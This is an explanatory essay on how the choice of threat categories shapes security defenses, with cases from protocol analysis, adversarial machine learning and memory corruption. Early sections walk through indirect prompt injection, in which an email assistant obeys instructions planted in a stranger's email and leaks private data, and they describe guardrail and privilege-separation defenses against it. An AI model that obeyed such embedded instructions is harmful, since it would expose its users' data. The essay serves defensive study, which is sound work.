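# How the categories chosen for adversarial research steer which defenses get built

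## Threat categories, threat models and the unit a defense judges

Adversarial research is the study of how people could use a computer system to do harm, how the system could do harm unaided, and how to prevent both. There are too many attacks to study one at a time, so researchers group them into threat categories and study, count and defend against each group together. Some group attacks by what the attacker can reach, others by the weakness an attack exploits or the damage it does. Computer security researchers have worked this way since the 1970s, and AI researchers have adopted the practice for both misuse (harm that people cause with an AI system) and misalignment (harm from a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend).

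"Steering" is the claim that engineers would have built different defenses if researchers had chosen different categories. The claim is plausible but hard to test. A category gives people something to count, fund and write tests for, but categories and defenses could also have a common cause. If criminals spend a year stealing passwords, researchers will write about password theft and companies will buy protection against it, even if neither group influences the other.

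### The basic terms

Security writers use several ordinary words in narrow senses. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *threat* as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation's work, its assets or individuals through an information system. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets such harm happen. Krsul (1998), in *Software Vulnerability Analysis*, complained that the field had no single accepted definition of vulnerability and proposed one based on policy, in which the rules about what a system may do determine whether a failure counts as a vulnerability. Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, define an attack as a series of steps that an attacker takes toward a result the system's owner has not authorised. A defense is anything meant to prevent, detect or limit an attack. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases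 with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems or defenses. A taxonomy is an organised set of threat categories with rules for assigning cases to them.

A threat model defines who the attacker is, what they can reach and do, what the defender must prevent, and what the defender will ignore. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for writers of internet standards, gives the last of these as one of a threat model's two purposes, since a determined enough attacker can break nearly any system. Its own model of the internet assumes that the attacker controls almost the whole channel between two machines but has not broken into either machine. Protocol designers who accept those assumptions will work on encryption and proof of identity, which protect a message in transit, and will have no reason to ask what effect a message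 might have after it arrives safely.

### One email, described three ways

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can read and send email. A stranger sends the company an email containing instructions addressed to the assistant. When an employee asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant reads the stranger's email, follows the instructions, and sends private data to an outside address. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, though some dispute the name.

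An access-based classification starts from the attacker's position, which in this case is that of someone who can only send text. *AttriGuard* (2026), which uses an email assistant as its example, describes an adversary who typically cannot access the model's weights or its direct inputs and outputs, and who interferes only through what the assistant reads. A defender who starts from access will first try to control whose text reaches the assistant, by verifying senders, holding back mail from unknown addresses, and keeping outsiders' messages away from it. These measures are a problem for most companies because they want mail from strangers.

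A mechanism-based classification starts from the weakness, which in this case is that the assistant treated data as instructions. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US government's taxonomy of attacks on AI, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many vulnerabilities of language-model applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. They compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. The natural first defense is some kind of separation. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) splits the assistant into two agents. The "Reader" takes in the email but cannot send anything, and it turns each message into a structured summary that the system validates. The "Actor" can send mail but receives only the summary. *AttriGuard* addresses the same weakness by checking what caused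 each outgoing action.

A harm-based classification starts from the result, which here is a disclosure of private data. A defender focused on disclosure will block or delay messages leaving the company that contain sensitive material, whatever prompted them. This control would also catch an employee who attaches the wrong file, but it would do nothing if the stranger's email had told the assistant to delete next week's appointments. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks first by the property the attacker violates, so they list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy.

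The three descriptions are compatible, and a working record can hold all of them. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the flaw's entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reads like a short version of the example. The entry covers access (the attacker needs a network connection and no privileges), mechanism (injection) and harm (disclosure of information). It does not mention email, but a social media post on Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* page, a commercial tracker's listing for the flaw, describes an unread message that the assistant retrieves when somebody asks it a routine question.

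A company can filter senders, split the assistant and watch outgoing mail all at once. The claim that categories steer defenses therefore has to be about which defenses people think of first, which they fund and test, and which they never get round to. The example makes that claim believable, but it is invented, so it can't show that real engineers behave this way.

### The unit of judgement

All three descriptions leave open how much activity a defense should examine before it gives a verdict. Designers must choose this unit of judgement, but they often do so without comment because it follows from where they install the defense. Rescorla and Korver point out that the basic unit of network traffic depends on the level being examined. It is a packet at the level of internet addressing, a whole message or a single command in email, and a request or a response on the web. An engineer who works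 at one of those levels tends to adopt its unit.

The stranger's email looks different in each unit. A firewall that filters packets examines addresses and fragments of data. It can drop a packet that arrives from outside under a forged inside address, but it cannot determine what the email means. If the unit is a session, one continuous connection between two machines, the defense can examine the whole delivery of the email. Evaluators in the late 1990s scored intrusion detectors by session. Nothing looks wrong in either unit, since the stranger has simply sent an email.

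Many current defenses for AI systems judge a single request or a single piece of text. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, includes two guardrail models, which are language models that screen text for other models. They are prompted to judge whether "the following text" is an attempt to override instructions or inject malicious behaviour, and they return one verdict per text. This may well be enough to catch a crude order to the assistant, but it is poorly suited to catching an order divided among several emails that each read as ordinary business.

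A defense that judges whole conversations can compare the employee's question with the email and the outgoing message, and detect that a request for a summary ended in a transfer of data. If the unit is the account, the defense can compare everything that one user or mailbox has done over weeks. A slow leak of one harmless detail per day would stand out only at this level.

Judging a larger unit requires the defender to store more and to read more of what innocent people write. The verdict also comes later, perhaps after the data has gone. A small unit can therefore be a sensible choice, but for steering it matters whether anyone chose it or simply inherited it from the way the problem was first framed. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) finds that research on prompt injection has mostly treated the problem as a yes-or-no question about whether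 a piece of text contains an attack. The paper argues that this hides the sequence of steps an attack on an email assistant must complete: the system retrieves the malicious text, the text gets past whatever defenses exist, the assistant decides to use a tool, and it gives the tool unsafe instructions. A defender cannot tell from a single verdict which of those stages is hard to detect or where to step in.

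Howard and Longstaff had made a similar distinction in 1998. They define an event as one action directed at one target, such as an attempt to log in, and an event may be authorised. An attack is a series of steps that may include such events. An incident also includes the attackers and their objectives. A defense that judges events one by one therefore judges parts of attacks, and some of those parts will be innocent on their own.

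### What a taxonomy ought to do

Security researchers once hoped to classify flaws as biologists classify species, giving each flaw a unique place. *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (Bishop and Bailey, 1996) describes this ideal. Such a classification would let designers anticipate flaws and monitors detect attempts to exploit them. Analysts could also count the known flaws in each class to help decide where to direct effort. On this view, categories are meant to steer defensive work, and the only concern is whether they steer it well.

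Howard and Longstaff proposed six tests for a set of categories. The categories should not overlap, and together they should cover every case. They should be clear enough that different people would put a case in the same class, and that the same person would do so twice. People in the field should accept them, and they should yield some insight. Many existing lists fail the first test. "Virus" and "logic bomb" (code that lies dormant until some condition sets it off) commonly appear as separate entries, yet a virus can contain a logic bomb. Howard and Longstaff also concede that any taxonomy only approximates reality and will fall short somewhere.

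The Copilot flaw shows how easily repeatability fails. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the listing from Spain's cybersecurity institute, classifies the weakness as command injection, while the current record uses the broader category of injection. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, but the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 under the same scoring system, because Microsoft counted some damage to data integrity and some effect beyond the faulty component, and the database counted neither.

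Bishop and Bailey's analysis suggests that such disagreements have a deeper cause than haste or vague definitions. They tried to place two well-known flaws in three classification schemes: one from the RISOS project at Lawrence Livermore and one from the Protection Analysis project at the University of Southern California, both from the 1970s, and a later one by Taimur Aslam. Each flaw could go in several classes under every scheme.

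One of the flaws was in xterm, a program that opens a text window on Unix machines. Some versions ran with an administrator's full powers and could save a log to a file that the user named. xterm checked that the user had permission to write to the file, then opened it by name. Between the two steps, the user could replace the file with a link to one they weren't allowed to change, such as the password file, and xterm would write there instead.

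This flaw's class in the Protection Analysis scheme depends on the viewpoint and the level of abstraction. From the viewpoint of xterm, it is an improper change, because the name came to refer to something else between the check and the use. From the viewpoint of the attacker's process, it is an improper deletion, because that process could remove the tie between a name and a file while another program relied on it. From the viewpoint of the operating system, it is a failure of indivisibility, because checking permission and opening the file should be one uninterruptible step. At a higher level of abstraction, where the whole directory is one object that programs read and write, the flaw is improper sequencing, because one process wrote while another was reading.

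None of these answers is wrong, and each points to a different repair. The developer of xterm could make the program hold on to the file it had checked instead of looking up the name a second time. The designer of the operating system could supply one command that checks and opens the file together. An administrator could limit who may delete files in that directory. Bishop later tried to address this problem in *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, which breaks each flaw into small "primitive conditions" that must all hold for the flaw to exist. The hypothesis is that preventing those conditions prevents the flaw, even if nobody has discovered it yet.

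People who classify security incidents professionally mostly accept that categories overlap. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, which security response teams use, warns that one incident may belong to several classes. Others decide what to classify based on whom they want to help. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, written for makers of detection tools, classifies flaws rather than attacks or vulnerabilities, because developers of high-assurance systems want to find a flaw whether or not anyone can currently exploit it.

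Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) wrote in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* that a taxonomy is "not simply a neutral structure". It carries a theory of the things it sorts, and anyone who wants a particular question answered must organise it accordingly. They sorted the same 50 flaws by how, when and where each entered the system. Thirty-two were introduced by accident, 22 arose while people were still setting requirements and designing the system, and 35 were in the operating system. They warn that the 50 are not a representative sample, so the counts are weak evidence about software at large, but they show how the method works. If most flaws are accidents, more code review and testing should help. If most of the serious ones are deliberate, those measures will help much less, and the money may do more good in hiring trustworthy programmers and in penetration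 testing, where friendly experts attack the system to find its weak points.

All three counts describe the same flaws correctly, but each leads to different advice. The analyst chooses which question to ask based on what they can change, and the flaws determine the answer. Sorting the flaws alphabetically by manufacturer would easily pass Howard and Longstaff's tests for clarity and repeatability, but it would give a designer almost no guidance on what to build.

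## Sorting threats by what the attacker can reach

An attacker's access includes at least four things. Position is where the attacker is, such as on the network between two machines, at a customer's keyboard, or on the company's payroll. Knowledge is what they know about the system. Permitted actions are what they can do, such as send a query or alter a message in transit. Budget is how many of those actions they can take. These four vary separately. A dismissed engineer may know everything about a system but have no way to act on it. An abusive partner who has the victim's passcode needs no technical knowledge. The attacker may also be an AI system using access that its operators gave it.

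Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive AI, meaning systems that label or score their inputs, by what the attacker can do and, on a separate scale, by what the attacker knows. They list six capabilities, including control over some of the training data, control over the source code, and permission to query the model. An attacker who cannot change a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, may still mount a much stronger attack after reading them.

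Sorting threats this way turns "secure" into a claim people can check, which is the best argument for doing it. Once defenders write down what the attacker can do, anyone can look for an attack within those limits, and one success refutes the claim. If the limits are precise enough, defenders can sometimes prove that no such attack exists.

*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) analyzes some simple ways of sending a secret by defining what an attacker can reach. It assumes that nobody can break the encryption, but that the attacker can obtain any message on the network and is also a legitimate user, who can start a conversation with anyone and receive one from anyone. In the simplest class of protocols it studies, users only add and remove layers of encryption. The paper proves that such a protocol keeps its secret if and only if every message carries at least one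 layer of encryption belonging to one of the two users, and a user who replies never applies their own decryption without also applying their own encryption.

One of their examples shows why the condition on replies matters. Alice sends Bob a secret that only Bob can read, and Bob confirms receipt by encrypting the secret for whoever the message names as its sender and sending it back. The saboteur intercepts Alice's message and sends it to Bob under the saboteur's own name. Bob follows the rules and encrypts the secret for the saboteur, who can then read it. The attack works only because the saboteur has a key and a name that Bob will reply to.

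### The Needham–Schroeder protocol and Lowe's attack

The same kind of access broke a much better-known protocol. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, proposed a way for two parties to prove their identities to each other over a network they do not trust. It relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can use Alice's public key to encrypt a message but only Alice has the secret key that decrypts it. It also relies on nonces, which are random numbers that a party generates for a single use. The protocol has seven messages:

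1. Alice asks a trusted key server for Bob's public key.
2. The server sends Alice the key together with Bob's name, signed with the server's secret key.
3. Alice sends Bob her name and a new nonce, Na, encrypted with Bob's public key.
4. Bob asks the server for Alice's public key.
5. The server sends Bob that key with Alice's name, again signed.
6. Bob sends Alice both Na and a new nonce of his own, Nb, encrypted with Alice's public key.
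7. Alice sends Nb back to Bob, encrypted with Bob's public key.

Only Bob could have read message 3, so Alice takes the return of Na as proof that Bob is there. Only Alice could have read message 6, so Bob takes the return of Nb as proof that Alice is there. If both already have the right public keys, they can skip the four messages to and from the server.

Seventeen years later, Lowe's *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (1995) showed that Bob's conclusion does not follow. The attacker, here called Charlie, is an ordinary user of the network with his own public key, and the attack begins when Alice chooses to open a session with him. She sends Charlie her name and Na, encrypted for Charlie. He decrypts them, re-encrypts them for Bob, and sends them on as if they came from Alice. Bob replies with Na and Nb, encrypted for Alice. Charlie can't read this reply,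 so he passes it to Alice unchanged, and it has the form she expects from Charlie. She decrypts it and returns Nb, encrypted for Charlie. Charlie now knows both nonces. He sends Nb to Bob, who then believes he is talking to Alice. Lowe points out that if Bob is a bank, Charlie can use the nonces to authenticate an order to move £1000 from Alice's account to his own.

Nobody breaks any encryption, and Alice and Bob both follow the rules. The repair is for Bob to include his name in message 6, so that Alice sees "Bob" where she expected "Charlie" and stops.

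### Did the early analysts assume honest insiders?

Lowe's attack needs a dishonest participant, and Paulson (2022) argues in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that the 1978 design was never meant to withstand one. Needham and Schroeder's intruder controls the network and can copy, alter, replay and forge messages, but on Paulson's reading has no identity as a user. They also wrote that they were serving "principals that choose to communicate securely". Lowe's attack cannot happen under that threat model, and Paulson reports that Needham himself held that the protocol met its goals.

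The original paper supports this reading less firmly than Paulson suggests. Right after the phrase about choosing, Needham and Schroeder set aside the problem of forcing all communication to be secure, so "choose" may mean only that people use the protocol voluntarily. They also explain that the server signs message 2 to assure Alice that she isn't getting "the public key of some miscreant". They had therefore imagined attackers with keys, although an outsider can generate a key too. They never state whether the intruder may be a registered user, and a careful reader in 1978 could have concluded either.

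By the end of the 1980s the assumption was explicit. In *A Logic of Authentication*, Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989) developed a formal logic for working out what each party is entitled to believe after each message. They allowed for hostile intruders but did not try to handle "the authentication of an untrustworthy principal", an exclusion they kept in the 1990 journal version. When they applied the logic to the public-key protocol, the only weakness they found was that neither party can tell whether the key from the server is current or a replay of an old one. The analysis otherwise succeeded, concluding that each party holds a secret and believes the other accepts it as shared by just the two of them. In Lowe's attack, Bob wrongly believes this about Alice.

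The same report makes it less clear that the threat model hid this attack. Burrows and colleagues also examined a draft of X.509, an international standard for signed communication, and found an attack by a participant. The intruder replays one of Alice's old messages to Bob, induces Alice to open a session with the intruder, and uses her reply to convince Bob that the old message is recent. The researchers suggested adding Bob's name to the last message, which is nearly the repair Lowe proposed six years later. They were led to the problem because they could not show in their logic that Alice's first message was recent. They had no such clue with the Needham–Schroeder protocol.

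The field already had the right category. Dolev, Even and Karp (1982) allowed the saboteur to be a legitimate user, as did Dolev and Yao a year later. But Dolev and Yao proved results only about keeping a text secret, for protocols built from encryption, decryption and attached names, so their results didn't cover mutual authentication with nonces. Special-purpose programs that searched for attacks also existed before 1995. Published threat models had therefore included a hostile insider for over a decade before anyone published this attack. This suggests that the choice of threat model can steer what researchers find only if someone also applies a suitable method to the right protocol.

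Lowe had only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe. By 1996 FDR, a general-purpose program that checks every state a small model can reach, had found the attack automatically and found none on the repaired version. A separate proof extended that result to systems of any size. In *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol*, Meadows compared the FDR approach with the NRL Protocol Analyzer, an older special-purpose tool. Analysts came to routinely give the attacker a registered identity as part of what they called the Dolev–Yao model.

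### White boxes, black boxes and small changes

Machine-learning researchers adopted the habit of specifying the attacker, and focused mostly on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's architecture, and the defenses. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to send it inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

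Hiding a model's details from attackers gives it only limited protection. Black-box attackers can estimate those details by sending many slightly different inputs, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool an image classifier. Attackers can also train a substitute model, use their full knowledge of it to develop an attack, and then try that attack on the target, where it often works.

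Much of this research concerns evasion, in which the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it. The usual threat model limits the size of the alteration:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Here $x$ is an input such as a photograph, $y$ is its correct label and $f$ is the model. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible while $\|\delta\|$, the size of the change, is at most $\epsilon$. Size can mean the largest change to any one pixel, the number of pixels changed, or the ordinary geometric distance between the original and changed images. Researchers usually set $\epsilon$ low enough that a person would still see the same picture.

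An attacker with white-box access can calculate how the loss responds to each pixel and change every pixel in the direction that increases the loss. One well-known attack does this in a single step. A stronger one, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and after each one brings the image back within the limit on how much it may change.

Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the defender's:

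$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

The defender chooses the parameters $\theta$ that keep the average loss low even after the attacker has made the worst permitted change. In practice, each round of training alters images to fool the current model, then adjusts the parameters so that the model labels those images correctly. The threat category directly shapes the defense, because the defender must choose $\epsilon$ and a way of measuring the size of a change before running the procedure, and a different choice produces a different model.

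Certified defenses go further and prove that no permitted change will work. In randomised smoothing, the system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise of strength $\sigma$ to each, and returns the label that the model gives most often. Suppose the winning label comes up with probability at least $p_A$ and every other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then no change with a geometric size below

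$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, $R$ is about 1.16. If black is 0 and white is 1, that guarantee covers an attacker who turns one black pixel of a greyscale picture white, but not one who does it to two. The system has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee also carries a small chance of error.

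Vassilev and colleagues report that both defenses usually lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, that adversarial training requires a lot of computation, and that smoothing certifies only some test inputs. They still count both among the few approaches that have held up. Many others failed. One pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and a later team defeated 13 published defenses with attacks designed for each. Stating the attacker was still useful, because it let critics show that a defense failed against the attacker it was designed to stop.

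### Do real attackers stay within the limit?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) objected that hardly any real attacker faces the formula's limit on how much an input may be changed. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over instead of changing its pixels imperceptibly. A spammer can write a new message from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers who claim a security purpose to describe a realistic attacker, including which inputs that attacker may choose, and to defend against that attacker.

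The cases of real evasion that Vassilev and colleagues collect mostly support the objection. One comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without solving any optimisation problem. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification with masks, deepfakes and other people's pictures. US prosecutors later described a man who used wigs to get past it in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. None of these people was trying to keep $\epsilon$ small. The phishing sample is biased, though, because it contains only pages the detector was unsure about, and so excludes any subtle attack that left the detector confident and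 wrong.

Defenders of the small-change model have replied that imitating criminals was only one of its purposes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) also lists testing a system's worst-case behaviour and measuring how far machine perception still is from human perception. Vassilev and colleagues likewise justify white-box analysis as a test against the worst case. Another argument for the model is that an attacker who may make any change may also make a small one, so a classifier that fails against small changes will fail against that attacker too.

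Resisting every small change doesn't make a classifier secure, since it can still accept a man in a wig. Some real attackers also can't make the changes that the formula allows. A sticker on a road sign, for example, has to work at different distances, at different angles and in different light, and it can't adjust each pixel of the camera's image. The small-change model is therefore a good way to expose a weakness but a poor basis for telling a customer that a product is safe.

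### Stating the budget

Language models complicate the question of access because customers reach them through interfaces that differ from company to company. Vassilev and colleagues organize their main discussion of generative AI largely by the attacker's point of entry: the supply chain of data and models, direct prompts, or material that the system reads from elsewhere. They also warn that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no proofs like those in cryptography, and engineers adopt most defenses because they seem to work.

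Whether a defense seems to work can depend on one unstated number. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) examines distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". AI companies object when competitors do this without permission. One defense, antidistillation sampling, alters the teacher's choice of words so that its answers remain useful to customers but make worse training material. Its developers had reported that it lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% while lowering the teacher's by 20%.

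That result assumed an attacker who asks each question once and trains on the answers as received. Libon and colleagues propose that researchers instead state how many queries the attacker can make, how many different questions they have, and what the interface lets them send and see. They kept the original models and training set-up, with 5,231 school mathematics problems, and varied the attacker. Deleting repetitive passages from the answers, which takes no extra queries, raised the student's accuracy well above the reported figure. With twice as many queries as problems, the student recovered almost all the lost accuracy at the three weakest of the five settings tested. Letting the attacker supply the first word of each answer added about five percentage points more and, with enough queries, led to nearly full recovery at all five settings.

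The argument for the larger query budget is also sensible. A paying customer who gets a wrong answer because of the defense will ask again, so it makes sense to assume an attacker will too. The experiment covers one defense and one kind of problem, but it shows that the verdict on a defense can reverse without any change to the defense.

### What practitioners report

Whether a threat model is realistic depends partly on the systems that companies run. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2024) compares the threat models behind the six most studied attacks on AI with survey answers from 271 people who work with AI in industry. All six threat models applied to some systems in use, but researchers often assumed that attackers had access to information that outsiders would not frequently have. The survey records how exposed practitioners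 say their systems are and does not count attacks, so it can't show which of the six does the most damage.

A smaller study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of what practitioners worry about. It surveyed 12 professionals online, five of whom had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five chose poisoning of the training data as the most apt attack on such networks, two chose altered inputs, and one chose reverse engineering of the model. Poisoning thus ranked above altered inputs, the subject of the $\epsilon$ formula and of much academic work, but eight people are far too few to establish that order.

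Kakkad and colleagues also found that concern about such attacks was associated with a background in security (p-values of 0.017 and 0.035 on two measures) but not significantly with a background in machine learning (0.101 and 0.056). With 12 respondents and several tests, the difference between 0.035 and 0.056 means very little. To study the academic side, they gave 15 students two security exercises built around a chatbot and a model that learns from its users. Nine of the students had previously learned about attacks on websites from exercises of this type, and only one had learned about adversarial machine learning. The professionals and the students answered different questions, so despite its title the study does not directly compare the threat models of industry and academia.

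### From classes of attacker to security levels

AI developers have also used access categories to decide how much security to put in place. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, deals with the theft of a model's weights, the learned parameters that would let a thief run the model independently. It ranks attackers in five classes by capability. From least to most capable, these are amateurs, professionals who take easy opportunities, criminal syndicates and insiders, routine operations by leading state agencies, and top-priority operations by the most capable states. Each class has a matching security level, which a developer reaches when its defenses would probably stop attackers of that class.

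Google DeepMind adopted the scale in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on precautions for dangerous capabilities. The policy recommends a RAND level for each of several capabilities, with higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Within about a year, a scale for classifying attackers was being used to specify defenses.

These levels are much harder to test than a limit on pixel changes. A company can hire people to behave like a criminal gang, but it can't commission a top-priority operation by a foreign intelligence service to test its defenses. RAND therefore also lists protective measures for each level. A developer can check whether those measures are in place, but that is only indirect evidence that a capable attacker would fail.

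Insiders are still a difficulty, as they were for the protocol analysts. Anthropic, another AI developer, defines its security standards by the attackers they should stop. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied its stricter ASL-3 standard, it amended that standard to leave sophisticated insiders out of scope.

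## Sorting threats by the weakness they exploit

A mechanism-based classification groups attacks by the weakness they exploit, so developers don't have to guess who will attack, as they do when security levels are tied to classes of attacker. The best reason to sort this way is that one repair can stop a whole group of attacks, whoever the attackers are and whatever they want.

SQL injection is the standard example. It works when a website builds a command in SQL, a database language, by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed into a form. Parameterised queries prevent this by having the programmer write the command with a placeholder and supply the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as part of the command. This fix works equally well against a teenager and an intelligence agency, whether they want to copy the customer list or delete it.

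A known fix still has to reach the people who need it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes how this happened with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but its use peaked only around 2010, when few of the sites that relied on SQL had dealt with the risk. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare on websites.

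"Whoever the attackers are" also has an exception, the person who writes the code. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* describes a tool that found many security flaws by checking whether programs compared user-supplied numbers with any limit, even a wrong one. This catches a forgetful programmer's mistakes, but a malicious programmer can defeat it by adding a comparison with a useless limit.

### From the flaw studies to a common list

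The two flaw studies of the 1970s, RISOS and Protection Analysis, sorted flaws for different purposes. RISOS used seven categories of operating-system flaws, mainly to help the people who managed computers understand what could go wrong. Protection Analysis used four general types and ten narrower categories because its researchers wanted to build tools that would find flaws automatically. They sketched algorithms for such tools but couldn't make them work, because static analysis (the automatic inspection of code without running it) was still too weak. The categories clearly showed which defense to build, but engineers had to wait about three decades for the technology.

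*A Software Flaw Taxonomy* (2005) had the same aim. It covered only flaws that are easier to find by inspecting code than by other means, and it allowed some to fit several categories. For example, a flaw caused by a badly specified interface between two components belongs in more than one category because engineers can detect and fix it in more than one way.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) began in the same year, for a different customer. Large organisations were starting to require security reviews of the software they bought, but they had no shared terms for comparing the review tools. *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration* (Martin, Christey and Jarzombek, 2005) proposed a standard list of weaknesses as a "measuring stick". Vendors would declare which weaknesses their tools looked for, testers would check those declarations against sample code, and buyers could write the list into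 contracts.

MITRE, the US non-profit that ran the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, built the list from individual cases. It had analysed nearly 13,000 vulnerabilities, and it drew on more than 1,400 examples to define 290 types of weakness in 28 groups. The plan was to publish the full list for toolmakers and researchers, a middle layer of 25 to 50 groups for software developers, and a top layer of five to ten for conversations that included business people. Vendors would then have a commercial reason to detect whatever was on the list. But Martin and colleagues were describing a plan, so their paper can't show that vendors responded.

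### Memory corruption: what counts as the weakness?

Matching one repair to each weakness is simple only if people agree on what the weakness is. Researchers have defined memory corruption, for example, in at least four ways, and each definition leads to a different defense.

C and C++ leave it to the programmer to keep data within the space set aside for it. If a program copies a long input into a short space, the excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory. That may include a return address, which records where the program should resume when it finishes its current task. In the classic attack, the input contained machine code, and the overflow changed the return address so that the program ran that code.

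If the threat is seen as foreign code, the remedy is to stop the processor from running anything stored as data. Engineers combined this with a ban on altering the program's own code, so a page of memory can be writable or executable but never both. Modern processors enforce the rule with almost no slowing down. *Control-Flow Hijacking*, a review of progress against these attacks, credits non-executable memory with "eradicating" code injection.

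Attackers didn't need to bring code, though, because every large program already contains plenty. They could redirect the program to one of its existing functions, or chain short fragments of existing code in an order they chose, a technique called return-oriented programming. In *Return-Oriented Programming*, Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues (2012) found enough fragments in the standard C library to carry out any computation on two very different types of processor. They concluded that the technique defeats every defense that tries to prevent malicious computation by blocking malicious code.

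Another defense, address randomisation, puts code and data at unpredictable addresses so that the attacker doesn't know where to jump. It fails if the attacker can make the program reveal an address. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) lists six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that got past both randomisation and non-executable memory.

*Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and Erlingsson, 2005) defined the problem by the path a program takes instead of the origin of its code. Before the program runs, an analysis maps the jumps it is allowed to make, and checks during the run block any others. An attack that chains together fragments of existing code makes jumps outside this map, even though each fragment is genuine.

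Control-flow integrity appeared in 2005, two years before the first paper on return-oriented programming, which is evidence against the idea that the "foreign code" definition blinded researchers. Deployment came later and was often partial. According to *Towards cryptographically-authenticated in-memory data structures* (2022), the coarse checks built into Intel and Arm processors confirm that a jump lands on a valid entry point, but not that it is the correct one.

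An attack that changes only data can succeed even against a perfect map of a program's allowed jumps. Suppose a variable records whether the current user is an administrator. An attacker who overwrites "no" with "yes" runs no foreign code and causes no forbidden jump, because the program follows one of its legitimate paths, though for the wrong person. *Non-control-data Attacks and Defenses* (2025), a review of such attacks, finds that they can bypass non-executable memory, randomisation and control-flow integrity.

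The broadest definition puts the weakness at the first step. A program violates memory safety when it uses a pointer (a stored memory address) to access memory outside the pointer's object or an object that no longer exists. Preventing these violations stops code injection, code reuse and the attack that alters the administrator variable.

Szekeres and colleagues already had this definition in 2013, and they attributed its limited use to the slowdown from enforcing it. SoftBound, a system that adds bounds checks to existing C programs, slowed them by 67% on average and covered only the out-of-bounds half of the problem. Protections that slowed programs by more than about 10% rarely caught on. Some also failed because they broke compatibility with existing software. Szekeres and colleagues called the obvious solution, rewriting everything in a safe language, unrealistic given the billions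 of lines of C and C++ in use.

This weakens the case that categories steer which defenses get built. If researchers knew the right category and companies still chose a faster, more compatible defense, the category didn't hold them back. It may still have mattered earlier, by making non-executable memory look like a complete solution, but speed and compatibility alone explain much of the delay.

### What memory-safe languages have achieved

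Google avoided the rewriting problem by using Rust, a memory-safe language, mostly for new code in its Android operating system. Rust's compiler rejects many programs that could misuse memory, and Rust programs check bounds at run time when the compiler can't verify them in advance. Programmers can mark a block of code "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't verify, such as controlling hardware.

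The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports that the annual number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android*, by Vander Stoep (2025) of Google's Android team, reports that they made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The industry figure is usually about 70%. The count matters more than the percentage because the percentage could also fall if other flaws became more common.

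Vander Stoep also reports that Google's historical data show about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++, against an estimated 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Rust estimate rests on a single flaw in roughly five million lines, which Google caught before release, so the 5,000-to-1 ratio is imprecise. But even ten such flaws would mean only two per million lines, a 500-fold difference. Age may account for part of the gap, since people have had longer to search the older code.

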